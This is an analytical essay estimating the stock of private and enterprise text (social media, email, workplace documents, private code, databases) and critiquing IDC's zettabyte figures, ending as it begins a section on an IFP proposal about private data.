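Three billion Facebook users who each write one 60-token post and five 26-token comments a month produce 6.8 trillion tokens a year, which Villalobos and colleagues round to 10 trillion before multiplying by ten years. On Twitter, 300 million users who each post 1.3 times a day at 7 tokens a post produce 1 trillion tokens a year, not 1.5 trillion.

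Villalobos and colleagues make a mistake in their Instagram calculation. They convert 66,000 posts a minute to "about 100 million per year", but 66,000 a minute is about 95 million a day, or 35 billion a year. They must have used something close to the correct number later, because 100 million posts could not produce the 800 billion tokens a year that they report. Even so, 35 billion posts with 8 to 16 tokens each contain only about 280 billion to 560 billion tokens. The recalculated row uses 12 tokens per post.

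The published figure for Reddit differs most from its stated inputs. The paper lists 60,000 posts a day at 48 tokens each and 500,000 comments a day at 21 tokens each. That is 13.4 million tokens a day, or 4.9 billion a year, but the published figure is 75 billion, about 15 times as high. The error could equally be in the daily counts or in the total, and the paper doesn't give enough detail to tell which.

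The choice of Reddit figure matters because a geometric mean is sensitive to one very small value. With the other three figures recalculated, the mean is about 510 trillion tokens using the published Reddit figure and 250 trillion using the recalculated one. Reddit arguably should not be in the mean, since it is an open, indexed platform that Villalobos and colleagues included as a sanity check. Without it, the mean of the other three recalculated figures is about 790 trillion, close to the published mean.

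Even with correct arithmetic, the method would be unreliable, because traffic is a poor guide to how much people write. People visit Instagram mainly to look at pictures, and they use Google to find other sites. In the published figures, Facebook has about 28 trillion tokens for each percentage point of traffic, and Reddit has 1.4 trillion. That twentyfold difference is why the four estimates range from 140 trillion to 3,000 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues say these estimates are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

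The scaled-up number also includes more than the deep web. Dividing by a share of all web traffic gives an estimate for the whole web, including Wikipedia and every other open site. Villalobos and colleagues use this estimate as the size of the deep web and add it to the indexed web, so they count some of the indexed web twice.

Adding up individual platforms avoids these problems but leaves some platforms out. Educating Silicon gives estimates for Facebook (140 trillion tokens), the Chinese platform Weibo (38 trillion) and Twitter (11 trillion). The Twitter estimate is based on ten years of 500 million tweets a day, minus a quarter for bots, at 6 words a tweet. It is close to the recalculated 12 trillion in the table. Both figures may be too low for recent years, since tweets in the blogger's own feed averaged more than 30 words.

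The two Facebook estimates, 100 trillion and 140 trillion tokens, are close but assume very different rates of posting. The blog Educating Silicon starts from Facebook's statement that it had 2 trillion searchable posts in 2015, which works out to 0.9 posts per user per day over roughly the company's first ten years. At the same rate, there would be about 6 trillion posts by 2024. At 17.5 words each, they would hold 105 trillion words, or 140 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues assume one post per user per month, which is 27 times fewer. That gives only about 22 trillion tokens from posts over ten years, and most of their recalculated total comes from comments, which the blog probably doesn't include.

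Facebook users probably posted more than once a month before 2015, because at one post a month even today's 3 billion users would write only 0.36 trillion posts in ten years, and Facebook counted 2 trillion. But the monthly rate comes from more recent statistics, and Educating Silicon suggests that people now post much less than they used to. If posting dropped to once a month straight after 2015, Facebook would now have a little over 2 trillion posts, containing about 50 trillion tokens. The posts therefore probably contain between 50 trillion and 140 trillion tokens, and comments would add nearly 50 trillion more.

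As a loose check, Educating Silicon mentions a report that Zuckerberg boasted of having more user data than all of Common Crawl. Common Crawl has about 130 trillion tokens, so if he meant text, his claim fits the upper half of the range.

With Instagram, Twitter and Weibo included, the large platforms hold roughly 150 to 250 trillion tokens. That estimate leaves out LinkedIn, Discord and comments on YouTube and TikTok videos, but those would have to hold several times as much text as Facebook to bring the total to 760 trillion.

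### Why the text is less useful than its size suggests

Villalobos and colleagues doubt that developers will get much out of this text, partly because of privacy. People wrote their messages and posts without expecting anyone to train a model on them, and using them would be "a grave violation of the privacy of the users" that would probably end up in court. A model might also reveal sensitive details from one person's messages to someone else. Educating Silicon says there may be ways to train on private data without such leaks, but that the consequences of a mistake would keep large companies from trying, and that intelligence agencies are more likely to use the data.

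The objection is strongest for email and chat, and weaker for public posts on closed platforms. Meta already uses such posts for training, so a good part of Facebook's text may be available to at least one developer.

The second objection is that social media posts are probably much less useful per token than web pages. Villalobos and colleagues do not measure this, and for instant messages they say only that the quality is not well documented. A typical six-word message makes little sense without the messages around it, and often without knowing the people involved. Some email is much closer to ordinary prose, so applying the same quality adjustment to all private text would probably underrate that email.

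This text is also split among companies. By the blog's figures, Meta handles about 70% of instant messages and Google stores a third of all email. Even if the law and their users allowed companies to train on private messages, each could use only its own share unless competitors agreed to pool theirs.

Even if someone combined all of this text, training sets would soon outgrow it. Villalobos and colleagues add about 1,000 trillion tokens each for closed platforms and instant messages to an upper estimate of 1,000 trillion for the indexed web. They calculate that this total of 3,000 trillion would delay the shortage of training text by about a year and a half, because they expect training sets to keep growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. Five years of email, which their total excludes, would supply 1,800 trillion to 4,500 trillion more tokens and add six to twelve months at that rate of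 growth.

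## How much text do companies hold in documents, chat, code and databases?

The two estimates of email and chat leave out most of what people write in their employers' own systems. Villalobos and colleagues have no figure for enterprise text. Educating Silicon mentions private documents and corporate memos but doesn't estimate them. The reasons it gives are that data is hard to get and that these documents probably contain little text compared to email, because people write emails far more often.

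That is true, but documents are much longer than emails. At the blog's 50 words per email, one 2,000-word report has as much text as 40 emails. Someone who sends 20 emails a day and writes one such report every two days produces as much text in reports as in emails.

Business email users would write as many words in documents as the world writes in email if each averaged about 870 words of documents per working day, which takes 22 minutes at 40 words a minute. This calculation uses the blog's assumption of 11 billion unique emails a day, or about 200 trillion words a year. It also assumes 250 working days a year and about 920 million business email users, the number implied by the Radicati Group's figures for 2015.

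The average business user probably writes less than that, since many jobs involve email but hardly any reports. But even a fifth as much, about 175 words a day, would add 20% to the total for email. So the blog is probably right that documents hold less text than email, but the amount may still be too large to ignore.

### What three company archives contain

Researchers or journalists have gained access to three large archives from inside companies, which give a rough idea of how much text builds up per person. The best known is Enron's email, which a US regulator published while investigating the company. The version most researchers use has about half a million messages from about 150 people, mostly senior managers. Most of the messages date from 1999 to 2002.

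An Enron email is about 470 tokens, based on the average length Villalobos and colleagues measured. That makes the whole collection about 235 million tokens, or 1.6 million per person. Over three years, this is roughly 500,000 tokens per person per year. Much of it is probably quoted replies or duplicates stored in other folders or mailboxes. If each message has only 50 words of new text, the figure drops to about 70,000 tokens per person per year.

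The Enron collection has surprisingly few messages, about 1,100 per person per year, or four or five per working day, including both sent and received mail. The Radicati Group's average business user handled 122 a day in 2015. People at Enron may have deleted most of their mail, and office habits certainly changed in between. Some messages are also missing because affected employees asked for their removal, according to the collection's web page, *Enron Email Dataset*. The collection has no attachments, so it can't show how documents compare with email.

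The *Avocado Research Email Collection* (Oard, 2015) contains both emails and attachments from 279 accounts at a defunct information technology company, called "Avocado" to hide its identity. It has about 2 million items, or roughly 7,200 per account, more than twice Enron's 3,300 messages per person.

Converting those items into tokens is harder because their lengths vary so much. They came from a set of Outlook files, according to NYU's library guide *Text Data Mining*, and Outlook files also store calendar entries and contact details. A calendar entry may have ten tokens and an attached manual 50,000. If the average item has between 65 tokens (a 50-word email) and 470 (an average Enron email), the collection has 130 million to 940 million tokens, or about 0.5 million to 3.4 million per account. Some accounts, such as "Leads", are shared, so the amount per employee would be somewhat higher.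 The collection doesn't include documents that nobody emailed.

The Panama Papers come closest to a company's complete files. In 2015 a source leaked 11.5 million files from Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that set up offshore companies. The firm had roughly 500 to 600 staff. The files span nearly 40 years and include about 4.8 million emails, 3 million database files, 2.2 million PDFs, 1.1 million images and 320,000 text documents.

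The leak has no published token count or average document length, but US federal court filings, another kind of legal paperwork, can serve as a rough substitute. Educating Silicon gives their average length as 9.1 pages of around 200 words, or about 2,400 tokens. At that length, the leak's 2.5 million PDFs and text documents would contain about 6 billion tokens. The emails would contain between 0.3 billion and 2.3 billion, depending on whether they average 65 or 470 tokens. Documents would then make up at least 70% of the text.

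This could easily be too high, because many of the PDFs may be one-page certificates or scanned passports. If every document were a single page, they would have about 0.65 billion tokens in all, still between a fifth and two-thirds of the total. A law firm produces more paperwork than most companies, so its ratio of documents to email isn't typical, but it shows that the ratio can be far from negligible.

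| | Enron | Avocado | Panama Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | about 150 | 279 accounts | 500 to 600 staff |
| Messages | 0.5 million | 2 million items, including attachments | 4.8 million |
| Documents | none | in the figure above | 2.5 million |
| Tokens | 30 to 235 million | 130 to 940 million | 6 to 8 billion |
| Tokens per person | 0.2 to 1.6 million | 0.5 to 3.4 million | 11 to 15 million |

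The Panama Papers have far more text per person mainly because they cover 40 years. That works out to about 300,000 to 400,000 tokens per person per year, which is within the range for Enron. The firm had fewer staff for much of that time, so the true rate was probably higher.

The leak takes up 2.6 terabytes. At 4 bytes per token, that would be 650 billion tokens, 80 to 100 times the count based on documents and emails. The rest of the bytes are presumably scanned pages, images and formatting.

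### An estimate per office worker

A rough worldwide total for enterprise text depends on how many tokens an office worker writes in a year, how many office workers there are, and how many years companies keep the text. The table below shows low, middle and high cases. It counts each message or document once, so copies in other people's mailboxes don't add to the total.

| | Low | Middle | High |
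|---|---|---|---|
| Emails written per working day | 5 | 15 | 34 |
| Words per email | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Chat messages per working day, 6 words each | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| Words of documents per working day | 50 | 200 | 600 |
| Total words per working day | 330 | 1,070 | 4,300 |
| Tokens per worker per year | 100,000 | 330,000 | 1.3 million |
| Office workers | 500 million | 900 million | 1,200 million |
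| Tokens per year | 50 trillion | 300 trillion | 1,600 trillion |
| Years kept | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Total stock | 150 trillion | 1,500 trillion | 16,000 trillion |

The conversion assumes 250 working days a year and 0.8 words per token. The high figure for emails is The Radicati Group's average for 2015, and the middle number of workers is close to the 920 million business users that its figures imply. The amounts of chat and documents and the numbers of years are guesses, although five years matches Educating Silicon's guess for email.

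The email volumes fit the earlier estimates fairly well. In the middle case, office workers write about 9 billion emails a day, averaged over the whole year, which would be most of the blog's estimate of 11 billion for everyone. In the high case they write 28 billion, almost the same as the estimate of 27 billion by Villalobos and colleagues. The yearly rates per worker also fit the archives. The middle rate of 330,000 tokens is within the range for Enron and about the same as the low figure for the Panama Papers.

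In the middle estimate, companies hold about three times as much raw text as the indexed web, which has 510 trillion tokens. But 70% of the companies' text is business email, which is already counted in the totals for the world's email. Without email, the middle estimate is about 450 trillion tokens of documents and chat, slightly less than the indexed web. The corresponding low and high estimates are about 40 trillion and 3,400 trillion.

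This number should be added to the earlier estimates for email and private messaging, and it suggests that Educating Silicon was wrong to leave this text out. In the middle case, people write about 40% as much in documents and work chat as in business email. But that result depends on a guess that they write 200 words of documents a day, and a guess of 50 would lower it to about 23%.

Typing speed sets an upper limit on how much text people can write. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people writing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, or 7 million words each. This requires them to write on all 365 days. With 250 working days, the limit is 4.8 million words, or 6 million tokens, per person. For 900 million office workers, that comes to 5,400 trillion tokens a year and 27,000 trillion over five years.

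The middle case is about 6% of this limit, or 27 minutes of typing per working day. The high case is 22%, or an hour and 48 minutes. That much typing is plausible for a lawyer or a programmer but hard to believe as an average for 1.2 billion people, most of whom also have meetings, phone calls and customers. So companies have probably kept well below 16,000 trillion tokens of the text people have typed at work.

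Meeting transcripts, which nobody has to type, could change the estimate more than any input in the table. At 140 words a minute, the speaking rate that Educating Silicon uses, an hour-long meeting produces 8,400 words. If five people attend, that is 1,680 words each, compared with the 1,070 words that each of them types in a day in the middle case. If every worker spent an hour a day in such meetings and the company kept the transcripts, its text would more than double, though much of the added text would be small talk or questions about screen sharing.

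AI also adds to this text. OpenAI's models generated 100 billion words a day in 2024, according to a report that Villalobos and colleagues cite. That is 36.5 trillion words a year, or about 15% of the middle estimate for what all office workers type in a year. Nobody knows how much of the models' output went into work documents, but a company's files can now grow faster than its employees can type.

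### What the archives of failed startups sell for

Companies can now sell some of their internal text. When the transcription and captioning company cielo24 closed, it sold 13 years of Slack messages (workplace chat), Jira tickets (task records) and emails to AI developers for "hundreds of thousands of dollars," according to Forbes' *AI's New Training Data* (2026). SimpleClosure, a startup that helps other companies shut down, arranged the sale.

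Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives* reports that SimpleClosure processed nearly 100 deals in a year for failed companies' Slack chats and emails, at $10,000 to $100,000 per company. According to Futurism's *Whale Fall*, the deals recovered over $1 million in total for the founders.

These numbers don't fit together well. A hundred deals at the minimum price of $10,000 would come to $1 million, so if the total was only slightly higher, nearly every company got about $10,000. The cielo24 sale is also above the reported range, and would alone account for at least a fifth of $1 million. It may not have been one of the hundred deals, or "over $1 million" may mean several million.

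The only hint about the size of any of these archives is that cielo24's employees had "multi-terabyte" Google Drives. Most of that data can't be typed text, because one terabyte of plain text is 250 billion tokens, which would take a person typing all day at the limit above about 42,000 years. As a captioning company, cielo24 presumably has a lot of video.

The number of employees gives a better guess at the amount of text. A startup with 20 employees that lasted five years would have about 33 million tokens at the middle rate of 330,000 per worker per year. A hundred startups of that size would have 3.3 billion tokens, about one ten-thousandth of a 30-trillion-token training set. At the reported prices, buyers would pay $300 to $3,000 per million tokens.

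Buyers evidently want this text for its record of how work gets done, rather than for its volume. Gizmodo reports that developers use it to build "reinforcement learning gyms", simulated workplaces in which AI agents practise office tasks, and that Anthropic's leaders reportedly discussed spending up to $1 billion on such gyms. Having a company's chat, tickets, documents and code together helps because they show how a piece of work went from request to result. A random sample of emails from a thousand companies would be much less useful for this purpose, even if it had more tokens.

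The sales also give weak evidence about how long the average company keeps text, since only companies that kept their whole history can sell it. The cielo24 archive covered 13 years, compared with the five assumed in the middle case. If every company had kept 13 years of text, and people had always written at the same rate, the middle total would rise from 1,500 trillion to about 3,900 trillion tokens.

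Companies usually sell only part of an archive. TechSpot reports that SimpleClosure decides which data a company can sell and removes personal information before licensing the rest. Privacy advocates doubt this is enough. Marc Rotenberg, the founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told Forbes that workplace messages come from "identifiable people" and are not generic data.

### Private code

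Figures from GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, seem to show how much of the world's code is private. Developers keep each project in a repository, a folder that also records the history of every file. It's FOSS's *GitHub's 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends* (2025) summarizes that year's edition of Octoverse, GitHub's annual report. The site had 630 million repositories, and 63% of them were public, but 81.5% of contributions went to private ones.

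Both percentages can be right because the average private repository is much more active. The percentages imply that it received about 7.5 times as many contributions in the year as the average public one. Many public repositories are probably experiments and class exercises that nobody has touched for years.

The 81.5% is a share of contributions, though people easily mistake it for a share of code. The German technology site heise made this mistake in *GitHub* (2025), writing that private repositories account for around 82% of the source code on GitHub. It also reported almost 5 billion projects used by paying companies and teams, but GitHub has only 630 million projects. The 5 billion must be contributions. GitHub counted 1.12 billion contributions to public projects, and if those were 18.5% of the total, private projects received about 4.9 billion.

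The number of contributions is a poor measure of how much text somebody wrote. A developer who changes a time limit in a program from 30 seconds to 60, and later to 45, makes two commits (saved sets of changes) without making the program any longer. Another developer might upload ten years of work, a million lines of code, in a single commit. Yearly contributions also count only the changes made that year, so a program that nobody changed in 2025 received none, even though all its tokens still exist.

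GitHub's counts are inconsistent. GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* calls the events "pushes" in the title and "commits" in the text, although one push can upload several commits. The newest edition, GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), appeared in October 2026 and uses very different totals. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports 34.3 billion commits in the year to September 2026, up from 12.9 billion the year before. But the 2025 edition gave nearly 1 billion commits for almost the same earlier year. GitHub must have changed what it counts, since 12.9 billion is about 13 times that figure.

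According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), the activity totals in the new edition generally combine public and private repositories. Neither EconoTimes nor Rojas gives an updated private share. Rojas reports 2.5 billion public contributions, more than twice the 2025 figure of 1.12 billion, but without a comparable total for all contributions, this doesn't show whether the private share rose or fell.

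The main estimate of private code is Educating Silicon's 20 trillion tokens. The estimate starts from guesses that people have written 1 trillion to 3 trillion lines of code in total. In a small sample of files from GitHub, lines averaged 39.4 characters, or about 10 tokens at 4 characters per token. All code ever written would then be 10 trillion to 30 trillion tokens, compared with about 0.8 trillion tokens of public code in The Stack v2. Most of the difference should be private, but according to the blog, a substantial amount has probably been lost. The private code that still exists could therefore be well below 20 trillion tokens.

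The figure for public code may also be too low, which would leave less of the total for private code. If public code amounts to the 7.4 trillion tokens that Microsoft collected, private and lost code together would come to 2.6 trillion tokens out of a total of 10 trillion, or about 23 trillion out of a total of 30 trillion.

GitHub's private share gives another rough estimate, assuming tokens are split between private and public in the same way as contributions. With 81.5% of contributions private, there would be 4.4 tokens of private code for each public one. That gives 3.5 trillion private tokens based on The Stack v2, or 33 trillion based on Microsoft's collection. Because contributions are a poor guide to tokens, this shows at most that 20 trillion isn't absurd. Code on companies' own servers would add to these totals.

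Even 30 trillion tokens of private code would be only 2% of the middle estimate for enterprise text. Private code deserves more attention than its size suggests because it is similar to the data AI developers already train on, and because code that runs has passed a basic test, while emails have no comparable check.

Estimates of all code ever written are also going out of date, because they are based on decades of human programming. Rojas reports that AI agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the pull requests (proposed changes to a project) on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March. That was 110 million pull requests. If each one added 100 lines, or 1,000 tokens, agents would be drafting 1.3 trillion tokens of code a year at that rate, more than all the public code in The Stack v2. The 100 lines are a guess, and people will reject or rewrite some of the drafts.

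### What a database holds

Companies also keep huge amounts of data in databases, and a lot of it consists of letters and digits. Very little of it is prose. Here is what one row in a shop's table of orders might look like:

| Column | Value |
|---|---|
| Order number | 48210377 |
| Customer number | 90211 |
| Product number | 5567 |
| Quantity | 3 |
| Price | 14.95 |
| Time | 2026-03-14 09:26:53 |
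| Status | SHIPPED |

The row's values total 49 characters, and the only word is "SHIPPED". A large retailer might add a billion of these rows in a year. As plain text they would take up about 50 gigabytes, or 12 billion tokens at 4 bytes per token, which is as much as 37,000 office workers write in a year in the middle case. But a language model would learn almost nothing from the second billion rows that it hadn't learned from the first thousand. The rows might be valuable for forecasting sales, but that uses a different kind of model and data from language modeling.

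Rows like these are a large part of why Hilbert's figure for text in 2007 was so high. The database would be bigger than its plain text, since most databases add indexes to speed up searches, and companies keep backups.

Villalobos and colleagues consider scientific databases, citing an estimate that astronomy and genomics produce several million terabytes of compressed data a year. They write that, taken at face value, this is roughly a million trillion tokens, a thousand times their estimates for text, images or video. But they warn that the data is extremely repetitive and noisy, and that nobody knows how much it would help a language model.

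Some database columns contain written prose. A repair company's system might have a field where technicians describe a machine's fault and how they fixed it, and those few sentences could be more useful for training than a million order rows. Jira tickets and internal wiki pages are usually stored in databases too. The estimate per office worker already includes this text, because somebody typed it, so a separate figure for databases would count it twice.

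## What do IDC's zettabytes measure, and how much of them is text?

The largest numbers in debates about private data come from IDC, which estimates that the world generated about 218 zettabytes of data in 2025. IDC counts data in every format, and it counts the same data again whenever someone copies or watches it, so hardly any of the total can be text that people wrote. If all of it were text, at 4 bytes per token, it would be 5 × 10^22 tokens, a hundred million times the text of the indexed web.

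This yearly total, which IDC (2025) calls the DataSphere, includes copying and viewing, which can add far more than the original data. If a studio releases a film as a 2-gigabyte file and a million people stream it, the studio adds 2 gigabytes and the streams add about 2 million gigabytes, even if nobody saves a copy.

### How IDC builds the total

Nobody could record all of this data directly, so IDC estimates it by multiplying the number of devices by their usage. According to *The Digitization of the World* (Reinsel, Gantz and Rydning, 2018), an IDC white paper, the company starts with the number of devices in use in more than 70 categories, including petrol pumps and vending machines. It then estimates how much data each kind of device creates or captures and how much of that data people and machines copy and consume, and adds everything up.

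The devices fall into four broad groups: entertainment (digital TV, films, games), other imaging (surveillance cameras, medical scanners), voice, and "productivity". None is specifically for text, so a report written on a laptop presumably counts as productivity, which also covers servers and computers embedded in machines.

The outline is one page long. Hilbert found that a 2008 IDC study also had one page of notes on method, compared with over 300 pages for his own count. IDC sells its full reports, and a nine-page guide to the 2025 categories costs $7,500.

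IDC says the guide is meant to help technology companies decide what infrastructure to invest in. The DataSphere suits this purpose. A million streams of a film use a million times as much network capacity as one, so a network planner should count them all, whereas an estimate of how much text exists should count the film's script only once.

Storage companies have paid for the free public versions of IDC's estimates. EMC's *Digital Universe Invaded By Sensors* (2014) announced the seventh annual study sponsored by EMC, which makes storage systems. Seagate, which makes hard disks, sponsored the 2018 white paper. Both companies benefit if customers expect to need more storage, although IDC has also publicised how little of the data anyone keeps.

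### How little of it anyone keeps

IDC estimated that the world generated 64.2 zettabytes of data in 2020. According to IDC's March 2021 press release, *Data Creation and Replication Will Grow at a Faster Rate*, people and organisations kept less than 2% of this, or under 1.3 zettabytes, into the following year. The rest either existed only for immediate consumption, like a video stream, or sat in temporary storage until newer data replaced it, like footage from a security camera that records over itself every week.

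IDC measures storage separately, in what it calls the StorageSphere, which covers the total capacity of the disks, memory chips, tapes and other storage media in use, and how much of that capacity holds data. According to IT-Online, IDC adds up the capacity deployed over several years and subtracts that of devices that have failed or gone out of use. The StorageSphere is therefore a stock, and it stood at 6.7 zettabytes in 2020, about a tenth of the data generated that year.

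Much of that capacity was empty. StorageNewsletter's *Total WW Storage Data at 6.8ZB in 2020, Up 17% From 2019* (2020) reports that IDC expected the amount of stored data to grow by 20.4% a year from 2019, reaching 8.9 zettabytes in 2024. Those figures imply 3.5 zettabytes in 2019 and 4.2 in 2020, so storage was a little over 60% full in 2020. The increase of 0.7 zettabytes is about 1% of the data generated that year. That fits IDC's "less than 2%", especially since the increase leaves out new data that replaced deleted files.

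The gap between the two measures has probably widened since then. If capacity grew by 19.2% a year, as IDC forecast in 2021, it reached about 16 zettabytes in 2025. The data generated that year would have filled this capacity in 27 days, even if all of it had been empty. In the newest edition of IDC's forecast, *Worldwide Global StorageSphere Forecast, 2025-2029*, an IDC manager describes storage growth as marked by "uncertainty and restraint".

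### Forecasts and later estimates

IDC has been raising its figures for more than a decade. The table shows what it expected at different times for 2020 and 2025.

| Published | Data generated in 2020 | Data generated in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before December 2012 | 35 ZB | |
| December 2012 | 40 ZB | |
| About 2017 | 44 ZB | 163 ZB |
| November 2018 | about 53 ZB (interpolated) | 175 ZB |
| May 2020 | 59 ZB | |
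| March 2021 | 64.2 ZB | about 181 ZB (from the growth rate) |
| May 2025 | | about 218 ZB |

The two oldest figures come from EMC's *New Digital Universe Study Reveals Big Data Gap* (2012), and the 44 zettabytes from Bennett's *Zettabytes of rubbish data* (2021). The 2018 white paper put that year's total at 33 zettabytes. Reaching 175 zettabytes in 2025 would require growth of about 27% a year, and interpolating at that rate gives 53 zettabytes for 2020.

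IDC's later estimate for 2020 was 60% higher than its December 2012 forecast, and its later estimate for 2025 was 25% higher than its 2018 forecast. IDC attributes some of the jump in 2020 to people working, learning and entertaining themselves at home. But its May 2020 forecast already allowed for the pandemic, and ten months later the figure had risen by another 9%.

Part of that rise may come from a change of method. In the 2021 edition, IDC added new categories of data and devices and "refined portions of its assumptions and calculations to better reflect reality". The press release doesn't give the size of the effect, so readers can't tell how much of the rise is actual growth in data. The paid reports do have a section on changes from the previous forecast.

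The later estimates are also a weak test of the earlier forecasts, because they come from newer versions of the same kind of model. IDC's storage figures are better supported, since manufacturers know how many disks they ship, and the figures have changed much less. IDC forecast 6.8 zettabytes of capacity for 2020 and later estimated 6.7. The growth rate it then published implied 8.0 for 2021, and IDC's *Worldwide Enterprise Global StorageSphere by Vertical Industry Forecast, 2022-2026* gives 7.9.

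The 181 zettabytes for 2025 equals 64.2 zettabytes after five years of growth at 23% a year, the rate IDC forecast in 2021. Statista's *Volume of data/information created, captured, copied, and consumed worldwide* extends IDC's series in the same way and is probably the source of the 180 zettabytes that IFP and others quote.

*Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm*, a 2026 presentation by IDC's chief executive, Larini, gives the newest figure for 2025, 6.9 petabytes a second, and 17.1 for 2029. These rates come to about 218 and 539 zettabytes a year. Larini took them from the edition that IDC published in May 2025, so even the 2025 figure is partly a forecast.

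On its blog in 2026, IDC forecast 274.4 zettabytes for 2026 and 718.5 for 2030, with growth of 26.9% a year. Working back from 2030 at that rate gives 218 zettabytes for 2025, so the two sources agree.

### What companies generate

Most of the DataSphere now comes from organisations, and IDC calls this part enterprise data. The 2018 white paper forecast that the consumer share would fall from 47% in 2017 to 36% in 2025, leaving 64% for enterprises. The 2026 blog post implies a larger enterprise share. It forecasts annual growth of 31.1% for enterprise data, 13.5% for consumer data and 26.9% for the total. For these rates to be consistent, enterprise data must have made up about 71% of the total in 2025, or 155 zettabytes, and would reach about 83% in 2030.

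Those 155 zettabytes include much more than company documents. Reinsel and colleagues attribute the growing enterprise share mainly to sensors that run around the clock. Manufacturing generated the most data of the four industries they studied, about 3.6 of the 17 zettabytes for all enterprises in 2018, partly because of connected machines. Some of the enterprise total may also be consumers' own data. IDC said in 2021 that the enterprise part was growing faster because of the cloud's increasing role in storage and consumption, which suggests that IDC counts some family photos stored in the cloud as enterprise data.

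Cameras and sensors produce far more bytes than typing does. Reinsel and colleagues estimate that a self-driving car can create over 3 terabytes an hour, mostly video. In the middle case of the per-worker estimate, 900 million office workers type about 300 trillion tokens a year, or 1,200 terabytes of plain text. At 3 terabytes an hour, one car would produce that much data in 400 hours of driving.

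### One part in ten is original

IDC said in a May 2020 press release that the ratio of unique to replicated data was about 1 to 9 and would move to 1 to 10 by 2024. Larini's slides still give the original share as only one part in ten and describe the rest as "mostly regurgitation". At that share, about 22 of the 218 zettabytes for 2025 would be original.

IDC uses "unique" more loosely than developers do when they describe training data. It counts any data that a device creates or captures as unique, as opposed to data that people or machines copy or consume. If a camera films an empty car park for eight hours overnight, all eight hours count as unique. Deduplicating the 22 zettabytes the way developers deduplicate web pages would presumably shrink them much further.

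The ratio also covers all formats, and streamed entertainment strongly influences it. IDC expected entertainment to make up 40% of the DataSphere by 2024. A popular film might have millions of viewers, while most emails have only a few readers, so we can infer very little from the overall ratio of 1 to 9 about how often people copy text.

### Reading the zettabytes as books

Larini's slides compare the 17.1 petabytes a second for 2029 to "17B+ books" a second. The comparison treats every byte as text and implies about 1 megabyte per book. At 5.5 bytes per word, that is about 180,000 words, twice the length that the blog Educating Silicon assumes for an average book. The blog also estimates that about 180 million different books exist, so 17 billion books would be nearly a hundred times that number every second.

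The comparison only helps people picture a large number of bytes. Reinsel and colleagues also calculated that 175 zettabytes would fill a stack of DVDs that could reach the moon 23 times. DVDs are the better choice because they usually hold video.

Human speech gives a limit on how much of the DataSphere people could have written. Educating Silicon estimates that people say about 115 trillion words a day, based on 16,000 words each for the 90% of the world's 8.1 billion people who are old enough to talk. That is 42,000 trillion words a year, or about 56,000 trillion tokens. If all 218 zettabytes of the DataSphere were text, they would hold 5 × 10^22 tokens, roughly a million times as many. A transcript of everything people said in 2025 would take up about 230 petabytes, the amount of data added to the DataSphere in 33 seconds.

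By the blog's figures, email and instant messages contain about 1.1 trillion words a day, 1% of the number people speak. A year of these messages would take up 2.2 petabytes as plain text. Even if formatting made every message 20 times as large and each existed in 100 copies, they would make up only 0.002% of the DataSphere.

This limit doesn't apply to text that machines produce. A web server can write a line of text for every request it receives, with the time, the address and perhaps an error code. There may be an enormous amount of this text, but IDC doesn't give the amount in its public summaries. IDC's *Worldwide Global StorageSphere Structured and Unstructured Data Forecast, 2024–2028* divides stored data into two kinds, but neither corresponds to text. Structured data is mostly rows in databases. Unstructured data usually means everything else, so it includes both an engineer's report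 and an hour of security footage.

### Hilbert's shares by format

Hilbert's 2014 paper is still the best direct evidence on formats, though its data end in 2007. Besides text's 20% share of storage, Hilbert estimated the other formats' shares of storage and each format's share of broadcasts and telecommunications. The second row below combines his figures for broadcasts and telecommunications.

| Share in 2007 | Text | Images | Audio | Video |
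|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage capacity | 20% | 15% | 5% | 59% |
| Broadcasts and telecommunications | 0.8% | 0.3% | 4.6% | 94% |

The second row is the closer match for the DataSphere, because most of what IDC counts is data that people watch or pass on without keeping. Multiplying IDC's total by 20% would apply a share of stored data to a flow. Even 0.8% of 218 zettabytes would be 1.7 zettabytes, or nearly 8,000 times everything people say in a year. Most of this "text" would have to be copies, formatting or machine records.

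The 20% for storage is uncertain because Hilbert inferred it from internet traffic. He assumed that personal computers held the same mix of content as the average of web and file-sharing traffic, and that servers held the same mix as web traffic alone. He attributes this choice to "brutal practicality", because there was much better data on internet traffic than on disks. A company's file server, full of contracts and drawings, might hold a very different mix.

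Hilbert's shares are also hard to apply to IDC's bytes because he calculated them for fully compressed data. Under his maximum compression factors, text would be about 3.5% of the same material if none of it were compressed. But people nearly always store video compressed and often leave text uncompressed. If only the text were uncompressed, its share would be about 64%.

Text's share of transmitted data has probably fallen since 2007. By then, its share of internet traffic had already dropped from over 70% in the early 1990s to 27%, while video had grown from almost nothing to 54%, and film streaming was only beginning. Text's share of stored data is harder to judge, because Hilbert counted databases as text and IDC expects structured data to grow rapidly because of AI, automation and connected devices. That share could therefore have held steady or risen without people writing any more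 prose.

Educating Silicon estimates that all the text one could conceivably collect comes to 2,000 trillion tokens. That would take up 8 petabytes, about a millionth of the 8.9 zettabytes that IDC expected the world to be storing in 2024. Even if each piece of text took up 20 times as much space and was stored 100 times, text would make up about 0.2% of the total, still far below Hilbert's 20%.

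## Does private data exceed AI training data a million times over?

The September 2025 IFP proposal that compares 180 zettabytes with 180 terabytes argues that data is plentiful but AI developers lack access to it. Andrew Trask and Lacey Strahm, who wrote it, both work at OpenMined, a non-profit that promotes ways to learn from data without its owners handing it over. Trask is also a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

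### The argument for a million times more data

Trask and Strahm reply to people like OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who said that the field had reached "peak data". They agree that AI needs more data to keep improving. They say most of the big advances came from larger datasets, such as the labelled pictures of ImageNet or the web text used to train OpenAI's GPT models.

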